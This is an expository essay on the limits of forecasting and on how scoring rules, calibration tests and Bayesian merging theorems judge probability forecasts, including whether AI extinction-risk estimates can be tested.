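Social scientists can't rerun a society from slightly different starting points. They can, however, measure how much of the variation in an outcome anyone manages to explain in advance. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, divide the causes of success into skill, meaning any stable attribute of a person or product, and luck, meaning everything random. If S is success and Q is skill, the share of the variance that remains after taking skill into account is

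F = E[Var(S | Q)] / Var(S) = 1 − R²

R² is the share of the variance that a forecast explains. Suppose film revenues have a variance of 100, and the variance among films of equal quality averages 70. Then F, the share that quality leaves unexplained, is 0.7, and even someone who knows every film's quality exactly can't get an R² above 0.3. The formula assumes this perfect knowledge, but an actual forecaster's unexplained variance comes from both luck and ignorance.

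Martin and colleagues tried to separate luck from the limits of data and models on Twitter (now X), where data are unusually plentiful. They used 852 million tweets from February 2015 to forecast how many times people would repost a link, based only on information available before anyone had seen it. The content of the tweet explained less than 5% of the variance. Including the user's past success raised this to 42%, and to 48% for tweets with complete data. Past success alone did almost as well as all the features together, which they took as a sign that much of the remaining variance was due to luck. They acknowledged that someone might still find better features or models.

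They then simulated about 8 billion cascades of reposts on an artificial network. Each account passed a post to each of its neighbours with a fixed probability, and the forecaster knew both the starting account and how contagious the post was. When all posts were equally contagious, R² could reach 0.93 under conditions like Twitter's. When contagiousness varied by 15% from post to post, the maximum fell to 0.60, probably because highly contagious posts have especially erratic results. Errors in the forecaster's estimate of contagiousness also lowered the maximum. In one set of runs, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error rose from 20% to 30%.

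The simulation shows how quickly a ceiling can fall, but it can't show that real reposting is random, because its designers put the randomness in. *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents* (Ormerod and Evans, 2010) describes an older simulation of 1,000 people who each switch to a new behaviour once a large enough share of their contacts have switched. Nothing random happens after the set-up, so anyone who knew the whole network and every person's threshold could calculate the outcome exactly. Forecasts from a few facts about the people near the starting points explained between 32% and 46% of the variance on average, depending on the type of network. That is close to the Twitter result, even though full information would have removed all the uncertainty. An R² below one half therefore doesn't show how much of the remaining uncertainty better information would remove.

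Individual cases can also be hard to forecast even when averages are easy. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter study that explained only about a third of the variance in individual cascades, but its average forecasts matched average outcomes almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.98.

People's lives have proved even harder to forecast than reposts. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 research teams used data on 4,242 American families to forecast six outcomes when the children were 15. They had 12,942 variables on each family, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The organisers tested the forecasts on outcomes they had kept secret. The best R² was only about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a caregiver's layoff. The best entries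 did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables, and the teams' forecasts were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They distinguished what they called irreducible error, which remains even in the best possible forecast from the available variables, from error that arises because an algorithm learns imperfectly from a limited sample. Irreducible error comes partly from events after the child turned nine, such as a death in the family, and partly from circumstances that the survey never asked about or recorded only crudely. A better survey could reduce some of this error, but no questionnaire at age nine could have recorded events that had not yet happened. Forty interviews can show that these sources of error exist, but not what share of the unexplained variance each accounts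 for.

### Popper's argument about new knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that one kind of future event was beyond forecasting even in principle. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued against the idea that social scientists could discover laws of history and use them to foresee its course. The core of the argument is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
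2. No one can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore no one can predict the future course of history.

Few people would dispute the first premise, given the effects of steam engines and antibiotics. Popper supported the second by pointing out that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could have written down Einstein's 1905 theory of relativity in 1850 would have discovered it then. Popper also argued that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results, because it would have to do the work that produces them and would finish too late for the answer to count as a prediction.

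This is convincing about the *content* of a discovery, but the second premise covers the growth of knowledge in general. A forecaster can often estimate the rate or date of discoveries without knowing what they will contain. In 1965 Gordon Moore forecast that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling about every year for a decade, though he didn't know all the manufacturing methods that would make this possible. In 1975 he lengthened the interval to two years, and the industry stayed fairly close to that pace for decades. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to finish in 15 years and announced completion in 2003, about two years early, although nobody in 1990 could have written out the sequence.

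Counting can also give a probability. If mathematicians solve 2% of the open problems on a long list each year, the probability that they solve a typical one within ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Calculating this doesn't require knowing the proof, but it does assume that the rate will hold and that the problem is typical. A new idea can invalidate both assumptions.

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a nuclear chain reaction, and the first reactor ran in 1942. Rutherford's forecast was reasonable given the methods he knew, but nuclear power depended on one that nobody had thought of yet. Progress is easier to forecast reliably when it comes from many small improvements, as with computer chips, than when it depends on one missing idea.

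Popper's conclusion is also too broad if it covers every fact about the future. Everyone who will be 40 in 2060 has already been born, which puts an upper limit on their number whatever scientists discover. Popper allowed some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions. He ruled out predictions of history only so far as new knowledge affects it. This narrower argument is much stronger, but it still doesn't rule out assigning probabilities to when a discovery will occur.

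The physicist David Deutsch extends the argument to probabilities in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He uses "prediction" for conclusions about the future that follow from good explanations, and "prophecy" for claims to know what no one can yet know. He observes that people in 1900 did not consider nuclear power or the internet improbable, because they had not thought of them. He argues that if the possible outcomes are unknown, so are their probabilities. He therefore rejects the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that civilisation has a 50% chance of surviving this century.

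Deutsch is right that nobody can calculate Rees's number from a complete list of possible futures. But Rees's question is clear without such a list, and someone has to decide how much to spend on protecting civilisation. A person in 1900 could also have put a credence on the arrival of some major new source of energy by 1960, using the pace of earlier inventions as a rough guide. Deutsch would object that the pace depends on ideas no one has had yet. That is a good reason to treat such a credence as tentative, but it doesn't show that every credence would have been equally good.

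### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A weather forecast can affect how many people a storm kills, even though it has no effect on the storm itself. Palmer describes how relief agencies now send food and medicine in advance when the forecast probability of extreme weather passes a set threshold. A forecast of deaths that ignored this response would be too high.

Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the Oedipus effect. A prediction can help cause the event or help prevent it. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because customers hear that it will fail and rush to withdraw their money. A warning of an epidemic may prompt the measures that prevent it.

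A forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reaction to a forecast. Suppose publishing a forecast that a candidate will win a share p of the vote leads some supporters to stay at home, so that the actual share is 0.6 − 0.2p. A forecast of 60% would produce a result of 48%, but a forecast of 50% would be correct. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one forecast matches the result it produces whenever the result changes continuously with the forecast.

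If people react only above a threshold, there may be no forecast that stays accurate once published. Say an outbreak has a 30% probability if health officials do nothing and 2% if they act, and they act only when the published probability is at least 10%. Publishing 10% or more lowers the true probability to 2%, and publishing anything less leaves it at 30%, so every number the forecaster could publish is wrong. She can avoid the problem by publishing both probabilities, 30% without action and 2% with it. But the officials will either act or not, so the outcome can test only one of them.

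## How scoring shows whether stated probabilities carry information

A single day's weather can't refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, because the forecast allows for both outcomes. But a long record can show that a forecaster's probabilities are wrong, for example if it rains on only 40% of the days for which she said 70%. A scoring rule turns such a record into a number by giving each forecast a penalty that depends on the stated probability and on what happened.

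### Two scores that reward honesty

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the most widely used rule in 1950. Let p be the stated probability of an event, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is

(p − x)²

averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The log score, which the statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1952, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 80% costs 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't.

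Under both rules, a forecaster does best on average, by her own lights, if she states her real credence. Suppose her credence is q but she announces p. The Brier score she expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Her announced probability p does not affect q(1 − q). The other term is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise, so any exaggeration or hedging makes her expected score worse. Her expected log score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is also lowest at p = q. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule strictly proper if announcing the forecaster's actual credence is the only way to get the best expected score.

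Some natural-looking rules don't have this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and x, a forecaster with a credence of 70% would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%. Earthquake researchers ranked competing models for years with a gambling-style score without realising it was improper. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) proved that this score could give a worse model a better average score than the model that had generated the data.

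The Brier and log scores are both proper, but they can rank the same two imperfect forecasts differently when the true probability is small. Suppose the true probability of an earthquake is 0.1%. A forecast of 0 gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 0.25%, because it is closer to the true probability. Under the log score, the forecast of 0 is worse, because its penalty is infinite if the earthquake happens. *The problem with the Brier score* argues from similar examples that the Brier score encourages people to predict zero, so nobody should use it to choose between forecasts. That goes too far, since a forecast of 0.1% still gets the best expected Brier score.

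Which ranking matters depends on how people will use the forecasts. Foster and Hart (2026) point out in *Proper Calibeating* that every decision under uncertainty generates its own proper score, which is the loss from acting on the forecast. The flood wall described earlier is worth building only if the probability of a flood is above 5%, so the town council needs to know whether a forecaster can tell 1% from 10%, but not whether she can tell 40% from 60%.

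### What goes into a score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split a Brier score into three parts. Group the questions by the probability the forecaster stated. Let group k contain n_k of the N questions, with stated probability p_k, and let f_k be the share of those questions that came true. Let f be the share that came true overall, which is the base rate. Then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k (p_k − f_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k (f_k − f)² + f(1 − f)

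The first term is calibration error, the gap between the probabilities the forecaster stated and how often the events happened. The second is resolution, which measures how far the event frequencies in her groups of forecasts differ from the base rate. It is subtracted because more resolution improves the score. The last term is the uncertainty in the questions themselves, which she can't affect.

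Suppose 100 questions resolve and 30 of them come true. The base-rate uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 30% every time has no calibration error and no resolution, so she scores 0.21. A second forecaster says 80% on 30 of the questions, of which 24 come true, and about 8.6% on the other 70, of which 6 come true. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his resolution is

0.3 × (0.8 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0.086 − 0.3)² ≈ 0.107

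and his score is 0.21 − 0.107 = 0.103. The whole difference between the two comes from his ability to tell the likely events from the unlikely ones.

The log score measures the same difference in bits. For a calibrated forecaster, the average log score (with logarithms to base 2) is the entropy that remains after hearing the forecast. The first forecaster's average is 0.88 bits per question, the same as for the base rate alone, so her forecasts add no information. The second forecaster's average is 0.51, which means his forecasts carry about 0.37 bits of information per question beyond the base rate. Foster and Hart show that every proper score splits into a part for calibration and a part for how well the forecasts sort the cases.

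Resolution is usually harder to get than calibration. If the second forecaster had been overconfident and said 95% and 2% instead of 80% and 8.6%, his calibration error would have been about 0.010 and his score 0.113, still far better than the 0.21 of the forecaster who always says 30%. Someone who noticed the pattern could repair his numbers by reading "95%" as 80% and "2%" as 8.6%. Relabelling can't help the other forecaster, because she gives every question the same probability. Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in checking weather forecasts, likewise say that statistical correction can fix calibration but can't add resolution.

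Miscalibration can be corrected without hindsight. One can replace each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same probability. Foster and Hart (2022) prove in *Calibeating* that, in the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration error for any sequence of outcomes.

The split is less trustworthy when the record is short. If a forecaster never states the same number twice, each group contains one question, and her resolution comes out perfect even if she picked the numbers at random. Coarser groups reduce this problem but don't remove it. Someone who randomly sorts 100 such questions into ten equal groups will still show a resolution of about 0.02 on average. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that splitting a finite sample generally overstates how well the forecasts could score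 after recalibration. The total score doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on the grouping.

### Calibration without knowledge

Calibration is useful because a listener can take calibrated numbers at face value, but it is weak evidence of knowledge. Anyone who knows the base rate can be calibrated by repeating it. Two theorems make this evidence look even weaker.

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid considered someone who forecasts rain every day, learns each outcome the next day, and always updates coherently from the same starting credences. He proved that she must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. Each forecast is her best estimate given everything so far, so she expects her errors to average out. The result also holds for any set of days, as long as each day is chosen before its weather is known, such as all the days that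 follow a rainy day.

This has an odd consequence. Suppose she also names a temperature each day that she thinks tomorrow's maximum is as likely to be above as below. Over many years, the maximum is higher on 80% of days. An observer would conclude that she guesses too low. But according to her own credences, the chance of a higher maximum was 50% each day, whatever had happened before. She has to attribute the record to bad luck, and she can't correct for it without becoming incoherent. Dawid thought a sensible person would correct her forecasts anyway, and said the result had shaken his confidence that coherence applies universally.

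In a published comment, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but did not share Dawid's worry. He argued that coherence only requires a person's beliefs to fit together, and that the starting credences in the theorem would have to cover every future observation and discovery, which no human can manage. That makes it less alarming that real people recalibrate. On either view, a coherent forecaster's confidence in her own calibration follows from her coherence, so it is no evidence that she is calibrated.

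The guarantee also depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, looked at forecasters who don't learn the outcomes as they go, like anyone who makes a batch of forecasts about 2050 today. For a set of events she regards as interchangeable, such a forecaster expects to be calibrated only if she also regards them as independent. Suppose she gives each of twenty technologies a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and thinks they all depend on the same breakthrough. Then she should expect either all twenty to arrive or none, and her record to be badly miscalibrated either way, even if 50% was a reasonable credence for each.

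The second theorem shows that a forecaster can cheat a calibration test by randomising. Oakes (1985), replying to Dawid, described how to construct a pattern of weather that would leave any fixed forecasting rule miscalibrated. For example, it could rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and stay dry otherwise. But Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomises can get as close to calibration as she likes on any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen to defeat her, provided that the outcomes don't depend on the random draw she is about to make.

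Later researchers found very simple ways to do this. In one, the forecaster uses only the numbers 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and for each number she tracks whether it has rained more or less often than she said. It can't have rained too rarely on her 0% days or too often on her 100% days. So there is always either a number with an exact record or a pair of neighbours where it has rained too often on days given the lower number and too rarely on days given the higher one. If a number has an exact record, she uses it. Otherwise she picks at random between the two neighbours, favouring the one with the smaller error. Suppose it has rained once too often on her 40% days and twice too rarely on her 50% days. She says 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3. Whether or not it rains, the expected improvement in one record nearly cancels the expected damage to the other. Her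 calibration error settles near the small amount that the 10-point steps allow, even though she uses only her past forecasts and whether it rained.

*Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration alone can't distinguish real expertise from procedures that use no information. Olszewski (2015) surveys results showing the same problem in a broad class of tests that a true expert never fails. Someone who knows how one of these tests works can pass it without knowing anything about the process behind the data.

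The trick doesn't produce a good Brier score. Foster and Hart describe a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. Foster and Hart conclude that people should test experts by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone.

### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

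A Brier score of 0.10 means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Someone who forecasts whether the sun will rise can easily beat the best election forecaster. If people choose their own questions, average scores reward them for avoiding hard ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question whose probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. If the true probability is 30%, her expected score is 0.21, which is worse than her average. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) dealt with differences in difficulty by comparing each person's score with the scores of others on the same question.

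Comparing forecasters on the same questions also defeats the cheating strategies. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved that if one of two forecasters knows the true process, a simple test can identify which one within a fixed time. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, explain that the exception is when the ignorant forecaster's probabilities are close to the informed one's. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, proposed checking each forecaster's calibration separately for each probability the other states. A forecaster who always says 30% would fail this test, because on the questions where her rival says 80%, the events happen 80% of the time.

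Kavaler and Smorodinsky recommend comparing two forecasters by the likelihood ratio, and prove that this is essentially the only test that satisfies three reasonable conditions. The ratio is the product of the probabilities that one forecaster gave to what actually happened, divided by the same product for the other. Its logarithm is the difference between their total log scores. For the 100 questions above, the forecaster with resolution gave the actual outcomes a probability more than 100 billion times as high as the forecaster who always said 30% did.

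The forecaster who wins such a comparison may still give the wrong probabilities. Kavaler and Smorodinsky imagine that a fair coin toss determines whether it rains each day, while one forecaster always says 60% and the other 10%. After ten days, five of them rainy, the likelihood ratio favours the first forecaster by about 135 to 1, though the correct probability is 50%.

Relatively few shared questions are enough to detect a large difference in skill. After roughly 16 questions like those in the example, the forecaster with resolution would have about a 95% chance of being ahead of his rival. Real differences are usually smaller, so detecting them takes more questions. A superforecaster (someone selected for an outstanding tournament record) writes in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, published in Telling the Future, that it takes around 100 different questions to tell consistently accurate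 people from lucky ones.

### What a score can say about one event

A forecast can be scored only once the outcome is known. Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If the event doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio favours the second person by only 0.999/0.9, or 1.11 to 1. If it does happen, the ratio favours the first by 100 to 1. Even then, the result doesn't show that the first person's 10% rested on knowledge, since a third person who said 100% after tossing a coin would have scored better than both.

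*The calibration question* (1984) argues that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any particular event, and that calibration is a property of a person's whole body of opinion. This is right if it means that a good record can't show that a particular number is correct, but too strong if it means that the record is irrelevant to how far anyone should trust that number. A doctor whose patients recover about as often as she says they will has earned some trust about the next patient, because she makes the new forecast the same way she made the old ones. Knight had this kind of evidence in mind when he wrote about the track records of businessmen.

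A score can support a credence about a unique event only indirectly, by measuring accuracy on a class of questions that require the same skill. Whether such a class exists is a judgment that can't be determined from the score.

### Can anyone detect exaggerated tail risks?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that track records fail for another reason when the event is very unlikely. In their view, a forecaster could greatly overestimate rare risks and still have an excellent score, because everyday questions dominate the average. They call such overestimation "simply empirically undetectable".

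Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G answer different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. They say that each forecaster must answer around a hundred million questions with the log score, or a trillion with the Brier score, before there is a 95% chance that F has the better score.

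The paper derives these figures in a footnote, leaving out the constants. If ε is G's floor, here 0.01, the two forecasters differ on only a fraction ε of questions, and F's expected advantage on those is tiny. Averaged over all questions, the advantage is of order ε² for the log score and ε³ for the Brier score. Since the variance of the scores is about 0.1, the number of questions needed to tell the forecasters apart grows like 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

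With the constants, F's average advantage under the log score is about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question. The variance of F's score on a single question is 0.25, and G's is almost the same, so the difference between two separate questions has a variance of 0.5. For a 95% chance of being ahead, the advantage must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages, which gives

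N = 1.645² × 0.5 / 0.000025² ≈ 2.2 billion

The same calculation for the Brier score gives about 1.9 trillion, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the Brier score but too optimistic about the log score, given their own assumptions.

But nearly all of this noise comes from the two forecasters' answering different questions. One of them happens to get more near-certainties and the other more coin tosses. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical wherever the true probability is above 1%, and the luck on those questions cancels. The sample sizes then fall enormously:

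| What F and G answer | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 2.2 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| The same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

These figures are rough because they assume that the total difference in scores follows a bell curve. The distribution is lopsided, and allowing for this raises the 1,100 to about 1,400. With shared questions, the required number still grows like 1/ε² under either score, and a thousand or so well-chosen questions can be enough where Narayanan and Kapoor thought at least a hundred million would be needed.

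The log-score figures for shared questions involve the same number of rare events that happen. Among 110,000 questions of all kinds, about 1,100 have true probabilities below 1%, and five or six of those come true. Among 1,100 questions that are all below 1%, five or six also come true. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, proves a general result of this kind for forecasts of extreme values, such as large stock market losses. The effective sample size is the number of times the outcome goes beyond a forecast limit, and the number of days is almost irrelevant.

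Coelho also shows that ignoring this can make the worse forecaster look better. Until a rare event happens, the forecaster who gives it the lower probability is ahead, even if the other forecast is more accurate. Suppose 100 independent events each have a probability of 0.5%, and a forecaster gives each of them one in a million. There is a 61% chance that none of them happens, in which case she beats a rival who said exactly 0.5%. Her lead can then be significant on the standard statistical test for comparing forecasts. Coelho compared models of stock-market risk over windows of 250 days, in which only about six losses should exceed the limit set by a well-calibrated model. When the test significantly favoured the less cautious model, the ranking on the remaining days contradicted the result 18.4% of the time, compared with 6.9% when the test favoured the more cautious model.

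Gross exaggeration is easier to detect than the small floor in the thought experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare someone who gives a risk 1% with someone who gives it one in a million. If both give these probabilities on 300 shared, independent questions and none of the events happens, the likelihood ratio favours the lower forecaster by about 20 to 1, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Reaching the same ratio takes about 3,000 questions if the higher forecaster says 0.1%, and about 30,000 if they say one in 10,000. Earthquake researchers already collect forecasts that suit such comparisons. They divide a region into a grid of small cells and use each model to estimate the probability of at least one earthquake in each cell, which produces many shared questions with small probabilities. Neighbouring cells aren't independent, so the effective number of questions is smaller than the number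 of cells.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger point about the log score's asymmetry. A forecaster who says zero and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, which no later forecast can offset. They infer that someone with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end. Under a proper score she should actually report the mean, as they acknowledge in another footnote, but the mean can be close to the high end. Suppose she thinks a risk is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 10,000 or one in 100. Her middle estimate is 0.01%, but the mean is 0.34%. The higher figure isn't a bias in the scoring, because if she faced many risks like this one and her range was right, about 0.34% of them would happen. But an honest forecast of 0.34% may come almost entirely from the possibility that the risk is one in 100.

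### What this means for one-off extinction risks

Scoring people on shared questions can reveal a habit of exaggerating small probabilities. If someone has given a 1% chance to each of hundreds of possible bank failures, epidemics and coups, and almost none of them happened, that is a reason to discount the 1% she gives to human extinction. It doesn't show that her extinction estimate is too high, because she may reason differently about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that skill in one field may not carry over to a very different one. For example, an excellent record of forecasting elections wouldn't make someone's prediction that aliens will land within a year more credible.

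Extinction forecasts can't build a track record of their own either. If extinction happens, nobody is left to score them, so the lowest probabilities will score best in any record that someone can read. Asking the question again each year doesn't help, because anyone able to check the answers would find that they were all "no", whether the yearly risk was 1% or one in a million.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that forecasters can earn trust on nearer questions about AI. She argues that if the pace of progress consistently surprises someone, people should be slower to believe him when he says that AI is all hype. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that success in forecasting AI milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting further milestones. Scores on milestones can test part of a catastrophe forecast, but possibly not the part that matters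 most. Suppose two people both give a 50% chance that AI powerful enough to cause extinction will arrive. One thinks that such AI would cause extinction with probability 20%, and the other with probability 0.02%, so their overall forecasts are 10% and 0.01%. They could make identical forecasts about every milestone on the way and earn identical scores, while disagreeing by a factor of a thousand about extinction.

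## When evidence settles a credence and when the prior does

Nobody can score a forecast before the event, so two people who disagree about something decades away have to rely on evidence that arrives in the meantime. Bayes' rule determines how much that evidence narrows their disagreement.

Suppose two people start with credences of 1% and 50% in the same claim. Each year they both see the same new piece of evidence, and they agree that it is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. After ten years, each has multiplied her odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The one who started at 1% is now at 99.8%, and the other is at 99.998%. The evidence has settled their credences almost regardless of where they started.

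If each year's likelihood ratio is only 1.05, ten years of evidence multiply the odds by 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, so the two credences become 1.6% and 62%. Both people have updated correctly for a decade, but their credences still depend mostly on their priors. At this rate, the one who started at 1% needs 95 years to reach even odds, compared with five years at a ratio of 3.

In both cases the ratio between their odds stays at 99 to 1, because the evidence multiplies both people's odds by the same factor. They come to agree only because both credences get close to 100%, where a large ratio of odds makes a tiny difference in probability. After ten years of strong evidence, their credences that the claim is false are 0.17% and 0.0017%, still about a factor of 100 apart. Evidence can therefore convince two people that a catastrophe is very unlikely and still leave them far apart on how unlikely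 it is.

The example also assumes that they agree on the likelihood ratio. If they don't, the same evidence can push them further apart without either making a mistake. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by Nielsen and Stewart, gives an example with two polling experts and four candidates, the first two of whom belong to the same party. The first expert gives the candidates probabilities of 1/6, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/4 of winning office, and the second gives them 1/2, 1/12, 1/4 and 1/6. Their credences that the first two candidates' party will win are therefore 42% and 58%. They then learn that the first and third candidates have won their primaries. The first expert thinks the party has nominated its weaker candidate and drops to 33%, while the second thinks it has nominated its stronger one and rises to 67%.

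### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that such disagreements disappear in the long run under some conditions. In their setup, two people watch the same endless stream of data and update by Bayes' rule. Their disagreement at any moment is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event. If the second person gives positive probability to every event that the first does, then the first must be certain that the gap will shrink to zero. If the condition also holds in the other direction, both must be certain of it.

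Mathematicians call this condition absolute continuity. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that it is both sufficient and essentially necessary for agreement. It depends on what people rule out, and little on how far apart they start. As Nielsen and Stewart point out, credences of 99% and 1% in the same claim can satisfy it, but credences of 0.0001% and 0 cannot. Someone who starts at zero stays there, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero.

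People can also break the condition without noticing. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads 50% of the time, and another is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both give a positive probability to every finite sequence of tosses, so no such sequence can prove either wrong. But each has ruled out the long-run frequency that the other expects, and after a million tosses they will still forecast 50% and 60%.

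People who avoid this trap can still take a long time to agree. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. They start with credences of 11% and 89% in heads, and neither rules out any bias strictly between 0 and 1. After 600 tosses, their credences in heads on the next toss are about one percentage point apart, but their credences that the coin's long-run frequency of heads is above 64% still differ by 23 points. This second gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, so reducing it to one point would take more than 300,000 tosses.

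The theorem shares a weakness with Dawid's theorem on calibration. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) notes that, under the Bayesian interpretation, the theorem concerns only a Bayesian's own beliefs. Each person's prior makes her certain that agreement will come, but the actual world may be one to which that prior gave probability zero. Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality doesn't require absolute continuity. Nobody can give a positive probability to every possibility in a continuum, such as all the exact durations a boxing match could have. They also prove that under a somewhat weaker condition, a person must be certain only that the two people will either reach agreement or polarise.

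### Attempts to fix the prior without data

When evidence is too weak to bring people's credences into agreement, they could still agree if reason alone determined their priors. The oldest proposal is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them, such as 1/6 to each face of a die. But people can often divide up the possibilities in several ways, and the probabilities depend on which division they use.

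The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed this in 1889 with a question about geometry. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, then draw a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) at random. What is the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? Three ways of being indifferent give three answers:

- If both ends of the chord are equally likely to be anywhere on the circle, the probability is 1/3.
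- If the chord's distance from the centre is equally likely to be anything from zero to the radius, the probability is 1/2, because chords less than half a radius from the centre are long enough.
- If the chord's midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle, the probability is 1/4, because the midpoint has to fall in an inner circle with a quarter of the area.

In 1973 the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that Bertrand's chord problem has a single answer. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size or position, so Jaynes reasoned that the answer should stay the same if someone moves the circle slightly or changes its size. Only a probability of 1/2 for a long chord passes this test. Jaynes and a colleague threw straws at a circle on the floor, and the lengths of the chords fitted his solution. However, someone who picks a chord's two ends with a spinner will get a long chord a third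 of the time. Jaynes's symmetry describes straws thrown from a distance well, so it is knowledge about the process and can't be derived from ignorance.

Pierre-Simon Laplace applied indifference to an unknown frequency. If every frequency from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, and an event has happened k times in n trials, the probability that it happens on the next trial is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

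Laplace used his rule of succession to calculate the odds that the sun would rise the next day. He assumed 5,000 years of recorded sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, and got odds of 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what causes day and night.

The rule can be used for events that have never happened, but then the answer can depend on what counts as a trial, even when the question and the state of knowledge stay the same. Suppose the question is how likely a new type of chemical plant is to explode in its first year. If each year counts as a trial, the rule gives 1/2. If each month counts as a trial, it gives 12/13, or 92%, for at least one explosion in the first twelve months.

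After 70 years without an explosion, the yearly version gives a 1.39% chance of one in the following year, and the monthly version gives 1.41%. Seventy years of evidence have made the choice of unit almost irrelevant, just as ten years of strong evidence did for the two people in the first example. The forecaster still has to decide which plants to count and when the 70 years began.

Jaynes proposed a more general method in 1957. Among all the probability distributions that fit what a person knows, he recommended the one with the greatest entropy, because any other would assume information the person doesn't have. In his best-known example, the rolls of a die average 4.5 in the long run instead of the usual 3.5, and nothing else is known about it. The maximum-entropy solution makes each number about 1.45 times as probable as the next lower number, so the probabilities rise from 5% for a one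 to 35% for a six.

Most of the information here comes from the average, which is data. Without it, the method gives 1/6 for every face, as the principle of indifference does. For continuous quantities such as length, the solution also depends on the scale used to measure them, as in Bertrand's problem. Jaynes dealt with this by adding a background distribution to the formula, but someone has to choose that distribution.

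### When data leave only an interval

Knowing that the die's average is 4.5 narrows the probability of a six only to between 0 and 70%. A die that shows only fours and fives, equally often, has that average and never shows a six. A die that shows six 70% of the time and one the rest of the time has the same average. Jaynes's 35% is a choice within that range.

The economist Charles Manski has studied such cases since the late 1980s. He calls a quantity partially identified if unlimited data of a given kind would narrow it to an interval but no further. A quantity is point-identified if the data would narrow it to a single value.

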